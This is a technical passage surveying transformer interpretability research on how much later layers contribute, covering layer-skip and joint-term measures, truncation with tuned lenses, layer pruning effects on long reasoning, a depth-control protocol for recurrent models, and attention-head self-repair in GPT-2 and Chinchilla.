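A null result is more convincing if the test has been shown to detect an effect where one exists. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) in effect provides such a check by applying the same skip tests to "depth-grown" models. These models start training with four layers and repeatedly gain four more, copied from the middle of the model. One growth method, MIDAS, copies the middle block of four, while the other, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle. After the last copy, the model has the same architecture as an ordinary one, and the copied layers can change as training continues. The paper mainly compares three 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one grown with MIDAS, one grown with LIDAS and one trained at full depth throughout.

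The grown models had higher depth scores. On a task of finding a variable's value after a series of assignments, predictions read from intermediate layers of the ordinary model came close to their final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' predictions kept improving to the last layer. The late layers also affected one another. Skipping the second layer of a four-layer block strongly disturbed the third, and the third layer of each middle block drew directly on nearly all the layers before it.

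The grown models tolerated swaps of whole four-layer blocks better than the ordinary model did, but reversing the order of four consecutive layers hurt them much more than swapping blocks did. We would expect this if each block runs a similar short routine whose internal order matters. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) later found the same signs, including the four-layer cycle, in models that explicitly run the same four layers several times.

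So the skip test can detect dependence between late layers, and weak dependence is not inevitable in a transformer, since the training procedure affects it. The benefit of stronger dependence is less clear. At 1.7 billion parameters, all three models predict ordinary text about equally well, but on a set of simple reasoning tasks the ordinary model scored 34.8%, MIDAS 40.9% and LIDAS 47.3%. At 360 million parameters, however, MIDAS scored slightly below the ordinary model. Growing a model also changes much else about its training, so the comparison can't show that deeper computation caused the better scores.

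### Why single skips miss joint effects

Skipping layers one at a time can miss a dependence when the layers are redundant, just as it can with redundant heads. Suppose layer C writes a signal of strength 1 whenever layer A or layer B detects a name in the text. If both detect it, skipping either one leaves the signal unchanged, and only skipping both shows that C depends on them. If C instead writes the signal only when both A and B detect the name, skipping either one removes the whole signal, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

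Real models depart from simple addition in both ways. The examples below use either loss, which is the model's average negative log-probability for the correct next token, or perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

*No Free Swap* (2026) reports that skipping layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 5.1%, and skipping layer 15 raises it by 5.4%. Skipping both raises it by 11.8%, compared with 10.8% if the two effects compounded independently. Skipping layer 13 as well brings the increase to 22.3%, compared with 18.0% if all three effects were independent.

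Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured such interactions much more thoroughly. They divided the layers of four models into groups of two and tested removing every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), for about 53,000 altered models in all. Some groups, usually the earliest, were critical, meaning that removing one alone more than doubled perplexity. Among the others, removing two nearby groups together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage shrank as the distance between the groups grew, and was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

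*Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some layers twice, where removing several second passes together did less harm than the sum of removing each one alone. For layers 7, 8 and 9, the separate increases in loss totaled 24.65 thousandths of a nat, but removing all three second passes together raised the loss by only 8.07 thousandths. For layers spaced further apart, the sum of the separate increases almost exactly matched the increase from removing them together.

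An interaction in the loss doesn't show that one layer uses another's output. Su and colleagues show that, for small changes to the residual stream, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two layers change the stream by the same amount in the same direction, removing both produces four times the KL divergence of removing one, rather than twice, even if neither uses the other's output. To find out whether layers compute something together, we have to look at what they write to the stream.

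### Deriving the joint term

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, devised a measure of this kind, which they call the connected component of a set of layers. Let $g_1(h)$ and $g_2(h)$ be what two consecutive layers add to a stream $h$, and let $F^S(h)$ be the stream after running only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order. There are four possible runs:

$$F^{\varnothing} = h, \qquad F^{\{1\}} = h + g_1(h), \qquad F^{\{2\}} = h + g_2(h)$$

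$$F^{\{1,2\}} = h + g_1(h) + g_2(h + g_1(h))$$

To isolate what the layers produce only together, they start with the run that has both layers and subtract the two runs that have one. This subtracts the original stream once too often, so they add it back:

$$U_{\{1,2\}} = F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1\}} - F^{\{2\}} + F^{\varnothing} = g_2(h + g_1(h)) - g_2(h)$$

The joint term is the difference between what layer 2 writes when layer 1 runs and what it writes when we skip layer 1. If layer 2 writes the same thing either way, the joint term is zero.

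For an example with single numbers instead of vectors, let $g_1(h) = h$, $g_2(h) = h^2$ and $h = 1$.

| Layers run | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 only | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 only | 1 + 1² | 2 |
| Both | 2 + 2² | 6 |

The joint term is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. In the full run, layer 2 receives 2 and writes 4, so the joint term is 3/4 of what layer 2 writes. Kim and Lim report this ratio as their normalized measure. For two neighbouring layers, it also equals the effect $E$ that Csordás and colleagues measured, because skipping layer 1 changes layer 2's write from 4 to 1.

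The same alternating sum, known as inclusion–exclusion, works for a set $T$ of any size:

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h)$$

For three layers, it takes the full run, subtracts the three runs with two layers, adds the three runs with one layer and subtracts the original stream. The remainder is the part that no smaller set of layers can account for. Suppose a third layer in the example writes a copy of its input, $g_3(h) = h$. The full run then gives 12, the three pairs give 6, 4 and 4, and each single layer gives 2. The three-layer term is 12 − 14 + 6 − 1 = 3, and dividing by the third layer's actual write of 6 gives 0.5.

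In this example, the third layer only copies, but its three-layer term is large because it passes on the interaction between the first two. A large joint term therefore shows that a layer's write depends on a combination of earlier layers, but not that the layer itself combines anything.

The derivation also shows that a single skip gives only the sum of several terms. Skipping layer 1 changes layer 3's write from 6 to 2. The difference of 4 is the sum of the joint term for layers 1 and 3, which is 1, and the term for all three layers, which is 3. In the example of a name that either A or B can detect, the term for A and C is +1 and the term for all three is −1, so they cancel and skipping A alone doesn't change C's write.

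### Joint terms during training

Kim and Lim measured joint terms at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used text from Wikipedia and tested sets of two to six consecutive layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, for 35 combinations of model and set size. To test whether the joint terms matter to the output, they subtracted the joint term from the stream just after the last layer of the set during a normal run, then let the remaining layers continue. For two layers, this leaves exactly the stream that would result if both had received the same input in parallel. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

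The first two result columns below give the joint term relative to the last layer's write, at the earliest and final checkpoints. The last two give the factor by which perplexity rose when the joint term was subtracted from the final model, with the factor for the random vector in brackets.

| Model | Joint term, 3 layers | Joint term, 6 layers | Perplexity factor, 3 layers | Perplexity factor, 6 layers |
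|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 8.2 (2.8) | 19.8 (9.4) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 809 (2.0) | 1,253 (898) |
| OLMo-1B | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 2.5 (1.9) | 19.8 (7.8) |
| Amber-7B | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 1.8 (1.05) | 1.8 (1.20) |

The relative joint term grew over training in all 35 combinations. The smallest increase was by a factor of 1.6, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth became clear only after about 2 billion tokens of training, so it isn't a property of random weights. The largest growth factors, above 60 for six layers, reflect the tiny starting values as much as the final ones. The joint term and the rest of the write can partly cancel, so the ratio can exceed 1, and a final value near 1 doesn't mean that nearly all of the write is joint.

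Subtracting the joint term did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations, though the difference was sometimes small (factors of 3.9 and 3.6 for five layers in OLMo-1B). The size of the change therefore doesn't fully explain the damage. The control doesn't show that the term's joint origin explains the rest, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions that later layers read, so almost anything a layer normally writes might do more damage than noise of equal length. A stricter control would subtract an equally long part of the same layer's write that does not depend on the earlier layers.

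Kim and Lim also caution that the growth has two possible explanations. Joint computation may make a model more capable, or it may appear as a by-product when the model learns tasks that need several steps. Their data don't distinguish between the two.

### The limits of the joint term

Kim and Lim tested only consecutive layers. In a 32-layer model, only 30 of the 4,960 possible sets of three layers are consecutive. This restriction could miss interactions between distant layers. Su and colleagues found that interactions in the loss fade within about ten layers, which gives the restriction some support, but the loss is an average over a whole text. Mechanisms that matter for only a few tokens could link distant layers without changing that average much. Csordás and colleagues found strong direct links between layers that were far apart when they removed one layer's contribution from the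 input of one later layer at a time.

Like any ablation result, the joint term also depends on what replaces the removed write, and Kim and Lim use zero ablation. If layer 1 in the example writes 0.5 on average, and we replace its write with this average instead of zero, layer 2 receives 1.5 and writes 2.25. The joint term then falls from 3 to 1.75, or 0.44 of the actual write. Su and colleagues found that the interactions they measured in the loss persisted when they replaced removed layers with an average, which suggests that skipping is not the only cause of such effects. Nobody has yet shown the same for Kim and Lim's measure. The problem grows with the number of layers. For six layers, the formula combines 32 versions of the last layer's write, and 31 of them are responses to inputs that do not occur in normal use.

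The number of runs doubles with every added layer. Six layers need 64 partial runs, and all 32 layers of Amber-7B would need about 4.3 billion. Studying larger sets will therefore require estimating the joint term from a sample of runs.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Csordás and colleagues found that many layers hardly influence one another, while Kim and Lim found substantial joint computation in every model they tested. Where these effects occur in the model explains most of the apparent conflict. In Pythia-410M, the joint terms concentrate in a band of early layers, a little after the input. In six of the seven models, the strongest set of four layers lies in the first 40% of the depth. The skip tests also showed that early layers build on one another.

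| Model | Layers | Strongest set of 2 | Strongest set of 3 | Strongest set of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 1–4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 29–30 | 18–20 | 2–5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 2–3 | 15–17 | 3–6 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 1–4 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 29–30 | 28–30 | 27–30 |

The exceptions are harder to reconcile with the weak late-layer effects that Csordás and colleagues found. In Amber-7B, the strongest sets of every size are close to the output, and the same is true of pairs in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-1B. The two studies use the same formula for neighbouring pairs, so different definitions can't explain the disagreement, but they tested different models on different text. Csordás and colleagues also reported the largest effect for each pair of layers, whereas Kim and Lim averaged over tokens. Taking the maximum should make late effects look stronger, so it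 can't explain the weak ones.

A strong joint term near the output may not matter much to the model as a whole. In Pythia-410M, removing the strongest set of four layers raised perplexity from 34.7 to about 16,000, while removing the weakest set raised it to 156. In Amber-7B, removing the strongest set raised perplexity from 11.0 to 44.9, and removing the weakest raised it to 40.7. Running the skip test on Amber, or computing joint terms in Llama 3.1 70B, would show whether the late effects occur in only a few models.

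## Stopping the computation early: how much does the remaining depth contribute?

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer, the later layers still ran and could partly compensate. In truncation, the researcher runs only the first $k$ layers, reads a prediction from the residual stream at that point and compares it with the full model's prediction. If a 32-layer model has a loss of 2.9 nats after 16 layers and 2.1 after all 32, researchers usually conclude that the last 16 layers contribute 0.8 nats. For recurrent models, which run the same layers several times, researchers stop after the first $k$ passes instead.

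### What truncation assumes

If $h_k$ is the stream after layer $k$ and $w_\ell$ is what a later layer $\ell$ adds, the two predictions are

$$\text{full} = \mathrm{Readout}\Big(h_k + \sum_{\ell > k} w_\ell\Big), \qquad \text{truncated} = \mathrm{Readout}(h_k)$$

Truncation is a zero ablation of all the remaining layers at once, so it has the usual drawback that zero may be an abnormal value for their output. Suppose the last 16 layers add nearly the same large vector to every stream, whatever the text. That vector carries no information about the next token, but the readout was trained on streams that contain it and may produce nonsense without it. We would then mistake the effect of removing a constant for the effect of losing computation.

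The test mainly assumes that the readout works as well on an unfinished stream as on a finished one. The conclusion also depends on the measure of quality and on the test text, since some texts may need the later layers more than others. Models normally aren't trained to have an answer ready at layer 16. A model trained to do so might perform much better there, so a large loss of quality doesn't prove that the task needs the extra depth.

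### Fitting a readout to each layer

The tuned lens, introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adjusts the stream before reading it. For each layer, the researchers trained a matrix $A_k$ and a vector $b_k$, and left the model itself unchanged:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_k(h_k) = \mathrm{Readout}(A_k h_k + b_k)$$

The vector can supply the average of what the missing layers would have added, and the matrix can convert the stream into the last layer's format. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the full model's output, so the lens is trained to match that output even where the model is wrong.

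The adjustment matters a lot in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured certain tokens regardless of the text, and at most layers its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) compared several readouts at layer 12 of the 24-layer model Qwen2.5-0.5B. An early prediction counted as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability.

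| Adjustment before the model's own readout | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3–1.4% |
| Fitted rotation | 5–10% |
| Fitted rotation and one scale factor | 35–47% |
| Unrestricted fitted matrix | 61–78% |

Most predictions are already acceptable halfway through this model when truncation uses a fitted matrix. Without that adjustment, truncation would suggest that the first half of the model contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

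But a trained readout may itself do some of the computation that the skipped layers would have done. Suppose the residual stream at layer 12 encodes France, and a later layer retrieves the capital. Training can store the link from France to Paris in $A_k$, and the lens will then output "Paris" at layer 12, before the model has retrieved it.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests whether the lens uses the same information as the model. It finds the directions in the stream that most affect the lens's output, then erases each one in a normal run of Pythia 410M. At layer 18, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on information the model doesn't use. It can't show whether the lens or the model did the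 lookup, because the direction for France would matter to both.

Kaplan's results suggest a limit to what a stronger readout can add. Adding a small neural network to the readout at layer 12 raised acceptance on new text only from 63.8% to 64.5%, although accuracy on the training text reached 95%. However, a matrix fitted on prose scored 66.3% on prose but only 16.5% on code. A simple change of format should work for both, so either the format differs between kinds of text, as Kaplan concludes, or the matrix has also learned associations specific to prose.

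### Layer pruning and long answers

Layer pruning permanently removes layers to reduce the computation a model needs. It usually keeps the last layer, so the readout receives a stream closer to what it received in training than it does after truncation. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted the run of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the stream least, then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the mismatch. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45–55% of their layers were gone, then fell abruptly to chance. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Men and colleagues reported a similar result for their pruning method ShortGPT, which kept up to 85% of the original accuracy after removing 20–30% of the layers.

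The apparent contribution of deep layers depended on the measure even in the first of these studies, though their results encouraged the view that deep layers do little. After fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly with each removed layer and didn't jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Gromov and colleagues also found that removing any layers harmed performance on GSM8K's math problems and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation.

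The damage is greater when a model has to write a long solution. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, let two reasoning models write up to 8,192 tokens of working. In the intact models, accuracy rose with the length allowed. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B greatly reduced this benefit, and removing two eliminated it. Qwen3-8B still performed fairly well without one layer but not without two or three, although its MMLU score declined only gradually. The pruned models often repeated themselves. With layers selected using ShortGPT, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that repeated the same long sequence at least ten times rose from 10% to 40% after one removal and to 100% after two. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples almost eliminated this repetition but did not restore the original accuracy.

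Removing a layer can make a model fail at long reasoning even if that layer wasn't responsible for reasoning. If the removal makes each step fail 1% of the time, the model still has a 99% chance of answering a one-step question correctly, but only about a 5% chance of completing a solution with 300 dependent steps.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that this accumulation is not the whole explanation. They gave models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large drops in accuracy, so some layers matter for the arithmetic itself. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports sharp drops on GSM8K when middle or deep layers are removed from the same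 model. Summarization suffered much less in Shrestha and colleagues' tests, but this is only a single dissociation, so arithmetic may just be less tolerant of small errors.

They also removed a quarter of Llama's layers and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept nearly 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that require written answers. Even after full fine-tuning on GSM8K problems, it scored only 51.5% on that test, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. For these models, multiple-choice tests underestimate what the removed layers contributed.

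Averaging over tokens can hide failures in the same way. Kaplan built a system that emits a token from half depth when the readout is confident and otherwise runs the remaining layers. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B produced 69% of its tokens early on arithmetic problems. Arithmetic had the highest acceptability score of the seven kinds of text tested, at 87.4%, but the number of correct answers fell from 60 out of 60 to 12. A response has about 200 tokens and perhaps five of them contain the answer, so errors in those five hardly affect the average.

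### The Depth Control Protocol

In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) devised the Depth Control Protocol, a set of controls to separate the several things that truncation changes at once. They mainly test Sona, a recurrent model with 543 million parameters that they trained on mathematics. Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two reasoning blocks, here called A and B, each with its own weights. A normal run passes through A four times and then B four times. A learned embedding for each of the eight passes indicates which pass the model is on.

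The protocol uses three kinds of altered run, all with frozen weights:

- A **prefix** run stops after the first $k$ passes. This is ordinary truncation.
- A **repeat** run performs the first $k$ passes and then repeats the last of them until it has made eight.
- A **suffix** run performs only the last $k$ passes.

In the table, the number after each letter is the pass number that the model receives. The loss is the average over 200 held-out mathematical documents.

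| Run | Passes | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | A1 | 2.6426 |
| Prefix 4 | A1 A2 A3 A4 | 2.1178 |
| Repeat 1 | A1 A1 A1 A1 A1 A1 A1 A1 | 1.9595 |
| Repeat 4 | A1 A2 A3 A4 A4 A4 A4 A4 | 1.9987 |
| Suffix 4 | B5 B6 B7 B8 | 2.3579 |
| Full | A1 A2 A3 A4 B5 B6 B7 B8 | 1.2173 |

Ordinary truncation attributes the whole difference between Prefix 1 and the full run, about 1.425 nats, to depth. Dau and colleagues divide this difference by going from one run to the other in three steps.

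| Step | Calculation | Share of the gap | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 to Repeat 1 | 2.6426 − 1.9595 = 0.6831 | 47.9% | Block applications |
| Repeat 1 to Repeat 4 | 1.9595 − 1.9987 = −0.0392 | −2.8% | Distinct iterations |
| Repeat 4 to Full | 1.9987 − 1.2173 = 0.7814 | 54.8% | Composition between blocks |

The intermediate losses cancel, so the three steps always add up to the whole gap (apart from rounding).

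A fourth control measures how badly the readout's confidence fits the unfinished stream. It divides every token's score $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the prediction less confident without changing which token is most likely. Dau and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each depth. This lowered the loss from 2.6426 to 2.2566 for Prefix 1, with $T$ = 1.45, and from 1.2173 to 1.1967 for the full run, with $T$ = 0.91. The gap shrank to 1.0599 nats, so poor calibration accounts for 25.6% of the original gap. This share overlaps with the other three and can't be added to them.

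Dau and colleagues conclude that truncation makes depth appear to contribute about twice as much as it does, and that recurrent depth itself adds almost nothing in this model.

### Does repeating one pass remove depth?

The −2.8% does not support the second half of that conclusion. Repeat 1 and Repeat 4 both run block A eight times with the same weights and differ only in the pass numbers the model receives, so comparing them measures the effect of those numbers. If Sona had no pass embeddings, the two runs would be identical and this share would be zero, however much each pass helped the model.

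For comparison, a program can find the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess $x$ with $(x + 2/x)/2$. Starting from 1, it gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. All the improvement comes from applying the formula again to the previous result. But "step 1 eight times" and "steps 1 to 4, then step 4 four more times" are the same calculation, because every step uses the same formula. The protocol would therefore attribute all the improvement to block applications and none to distinct iterations.

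To see whether repetition helps Sona, we can instead compare runs that use block A different numbers of times:

| Passes through A | Loss | Loss with fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6426 | 2.2566 |
| 2 | 2.4197 | 2.0453 |
| 4 | 2.1178 | 1.8533 |
| 8 (Repeat 4) | 1.9987 | not reported |

Every increase in the number of passes lowers the loss. Going from one pass to four lowers it by 0.525 nats, and 0.403 of this remains after fitting the temperature. A recurrent model gets its depth by running the same block on its own output, so most of this improvement could really come from depth.

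The improvement from more passes could also be partly an effect of the readout, because more passes may bring the stream closer to a format that suits the readout without improving the information in it. Fitting a temperature corrects only overall confidence, so Dau and colleagues rightly call their calibration share a lower bound. A tuned lens fitted after each pass would be a better control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 47.9% for block applications comes from useful computation and how much comes from a better fit to the readout.

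Dau and colleagues defend their three steps as the only route on which each of the first two steps changes one quantity, either the number of passes or the number of distinct passes. That is correct if passes with different numbers count as different computations, but when the weights are shared, the number of distinct passes is mostly a count of labels. They acknowledge this difficulty for Huginn-0125, another recurrent model, writing that its single block makes the number of applications and the amount of distinct computation "identical variables". The same is true within Sona's block A.

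They also found that the eight passes of a normal run change the stream in largely different directions, and inferred that the readout does not use this variety. But eight passes labeled A1 could also change the stream in different directions, because each receives a different input. They did not report this measurement for the repeat runs.

The 54.8% is better evidence of distinct computation, because the last step replaces four passes through A with four through B, which has different weights. However, every forward pass in training ended with B, so the readout was never trained on a stream that comes straight from A. Some of the 0.78 nats may reflect this mismatch. Running B without A has a similar problem, because B receives input unlike its training input. Four passes through B alone gave a higher loss (2.3579) than only its last two (1.9376).

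The middle step does show that Sona hardly uses its pass numbers. Two other checkpoints gave shares of +0.5% and −0.14%. For the first two checkpoints, one 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero and the other entirely below. These intervals account only for variation from the choice of documents, and the variation between checkpoints was evidently much larger.

### Readouts trained at one depth or at many

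The calibration result has stronger support. Sona always ran eight passes during training. Its fitted temperature is between 1.43 and 1.48 at one, two and four passes, and 0.91 at eight. This suggests that the readout is adapted to eight passes and is about equally miscalibrated at the three smaller depths.

Dau and colleagues looked for the same problem in dense models, which are ordinary transformers whose layers all have different weights. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, calibration accounted for 16.5% of the truncation gap on general text. The fitted temperature was 1.91 after four of the 28 layers and 1.03 at full depth. For mathematical text, they report the share as 8.0% in one part of the paper and 3.3% in another. The size of the correction therefore depends on the text and the starting depth, but uncorrected truncation curves can also mislead for ordinary transformers.

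Repetition had the opposite effect in the dense models. Stopping Qwen2.5-Math after layer 14 gave a loss of 9.4 nats. Repeating layer 14 instead, for a total of 28 layer applications, raised the loss to 15.1. Dau and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit of repetition in Sona is not an artifact of the protocol. The result also fits the view that Sona's passes are useful, since training prepared block A, but not layer 14, to receive its own output.

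Huginn-0125 has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a core of four layers. The number of passes varied during training and averaged 32. From one pass to 32, the loss falls from 2.99 to 1.15, with almost all of the improvement in the first 16 passes. The fitted temperature stays between 0.94 and 0.99, and correcting it changes the gap by less than 1%. Dau and colleagues accept the lower loss as a real benefit of depth, but it comes entirely from repeating one block, which they don't count as depth in Sona.

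To test whether the training schedule causes the miscalibration, they continued training one Sona checkpoint for 1,000 steps in three ways, using the same data and random seed each time.

| Continued training | Truncation gap (nats) | Calibration share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3955 | 29.9% |
| Always eight passes | 1.3927 | 27.3% |
| Random number of passes within each block | 0.7877 | 34.0% |
| Stop after a random 1 to 8 passes | 0.1224 | 5.1% |

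The second row shows that extra training alone has little effect. In the third, the model always ran both blocks, so the readout never received a stream directly from A. The last schedule removed most of the miscalibration, and it was the only one to do so and the only one that included the states a prefix test produces.

In a follow-up experiment, Dau and colleagues tested this explanation more sharply by training one version of the model with always eight passes, a second with one to eight, and a third with five to eight. They recorded their predictions in advance. If training at varied depths were enough, the third version should have been well calibrated at every depth. If the readout must be trained at the particular depths tested, the third version should still have failed at one, two and four passes. Its calibration shares at those depths were 23.5%, −3.7% and 11.8%, which supports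 the second explanation. The experiment validates the calibration measure but not the label "distinct iterations", for which nobody knew the right answer in advance.

Training with random stops shrank the gap in loss between a single pass and the full run, as the last row of the table shows. It raised the full run's loss from 1.44 to 1.58 but lowered the loss after a single pass from about 2.84 to 1.70. Truncating the original model therefore greatly overestimated how much the task needed the later passes. The missing information was not necessarily present after one pass in the original model, because all the weights could change and training may have moved computation into the 16 ordinary layers or the first pass. The experiment used one seed and a checkpoint that was far from fully trained, so the figures may not carry over to other models.

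### Fitted readouts in tabular models

In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the tabular model TabPFN-3's own readout with fitted readouts across its 24 main layers, numbered from 0, on 72 classification tasks. To fit the readouts, they trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations for half of the rows to be predicted, and tested it on the other half.

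| Readout | Accuracy after layer 2 | Accuracy after layer 23 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 80.4% | 87.4% | 7.0 points |
| Fitted to each layer | 82.2% | 85.6% | 3.4 points |

Fitted readouts cut the apparent value of the later layers by half. About half of that reduction can be attributed to a poor fit between early layers and the model's own readout, which the fitted classifier beats by 1.8 points at layer 2. The rest arises because the fitted classifier is 1.8 points worse at layer 23, where the model's own readout has the advantage of having been trained together with the layers. With the better readout at each depth, the later layers add 5.2 points.

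With the model's own readout, the loss also fell from 0.490 to 0.284. With fitted readouts it hardly changed, rising by 0.007 (95% interval −0.059 to +0.077). This flat result may be due more to the classifier than to the layers, because a classifier trained on a small number of rows can produce poor probabilities even from good activations. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the 21 layers contribute nothing to the quality of the probabilities.

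For each layer of their tabular models, Balef and colleagues continued training the model's own readout on artificial tables, then applied it to real ones without fitting it to each dataset. Accuracy was already high in early layers of all six models, and in some, such as TabPFN(2.5), it continued to improve with depth. In both studies, the original readouts underestimated early layers, though how much depends on how researchers train the replacement.

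Later layers also contribute more for some inputs than for others. Gong and colleagues found that the predicted class had stopped changing by layer 9 for 72% of rows. The later layers improved accuracy more on rows close to examples of another class than on clearly separated rows. The same layers would therefore look less useful on a test set made up mostly of easy rows.

Gong and colleagues also ran one of TabPFN-3's pretrained layers repeatedly in place of the 24 different ones, which reduced accuracy. This is compatible with the success of Balef and colleagues' single-layer model. They trained that model's layer to run repeatedly, whereas TabPFN-3's layers never received their own output during training.

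## Removing attention heads whose loss other parts make up for

Hypothetical heads A and B each looked unnecessary when removed alone because the other could still produce the right answer. In 2022, researchers found a real case in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They removed the three heads that seemed to produce the answer to a simple task, and the model still got it right. Researchers have since disagreed about whether other parts take over the removed heads' work or stop counteracting it. Which explanation is right affects what we can conclude about a head when removing it does little harm.

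### The name-mover heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They measured performance as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the readout gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

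Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that one name has appeared twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. Three "name movers", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0). To check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed the model's early state at a name through each head's weights and then through the readout. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to.

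Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now raising the right name's score. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the subject.

They guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, so the model learns to work without them.

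### Direct and total effect

A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit through the readout, with every other component held at its normal output. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the head's output and let the later layers respond. The two would be equal, apart from normalization, if no later component responded to the head. If later components depended on the head's output to raise that logit, removing the head should lower the logit by more than its direct effect.

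In practice, removal often does less damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The formula can't show where the 0.3 came from, because the result is the same whether a later head adds 0.3 more or subtracts 0.3 less.

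### The Hydra effect and its mechanisms

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model, the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP sublayer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the sublayer's direct effect was larger than the damage from replacing its output.

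They found two kinds of response. When they ablated the attention sublayer in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable for ablations at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. At that layer, almost all of the response came from the MLPs rather than from other attention heads.

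Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 Small.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads rather than whole sublayers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

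Part of it comes from normalization. Before the readout, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no attention or MLP sublayer after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

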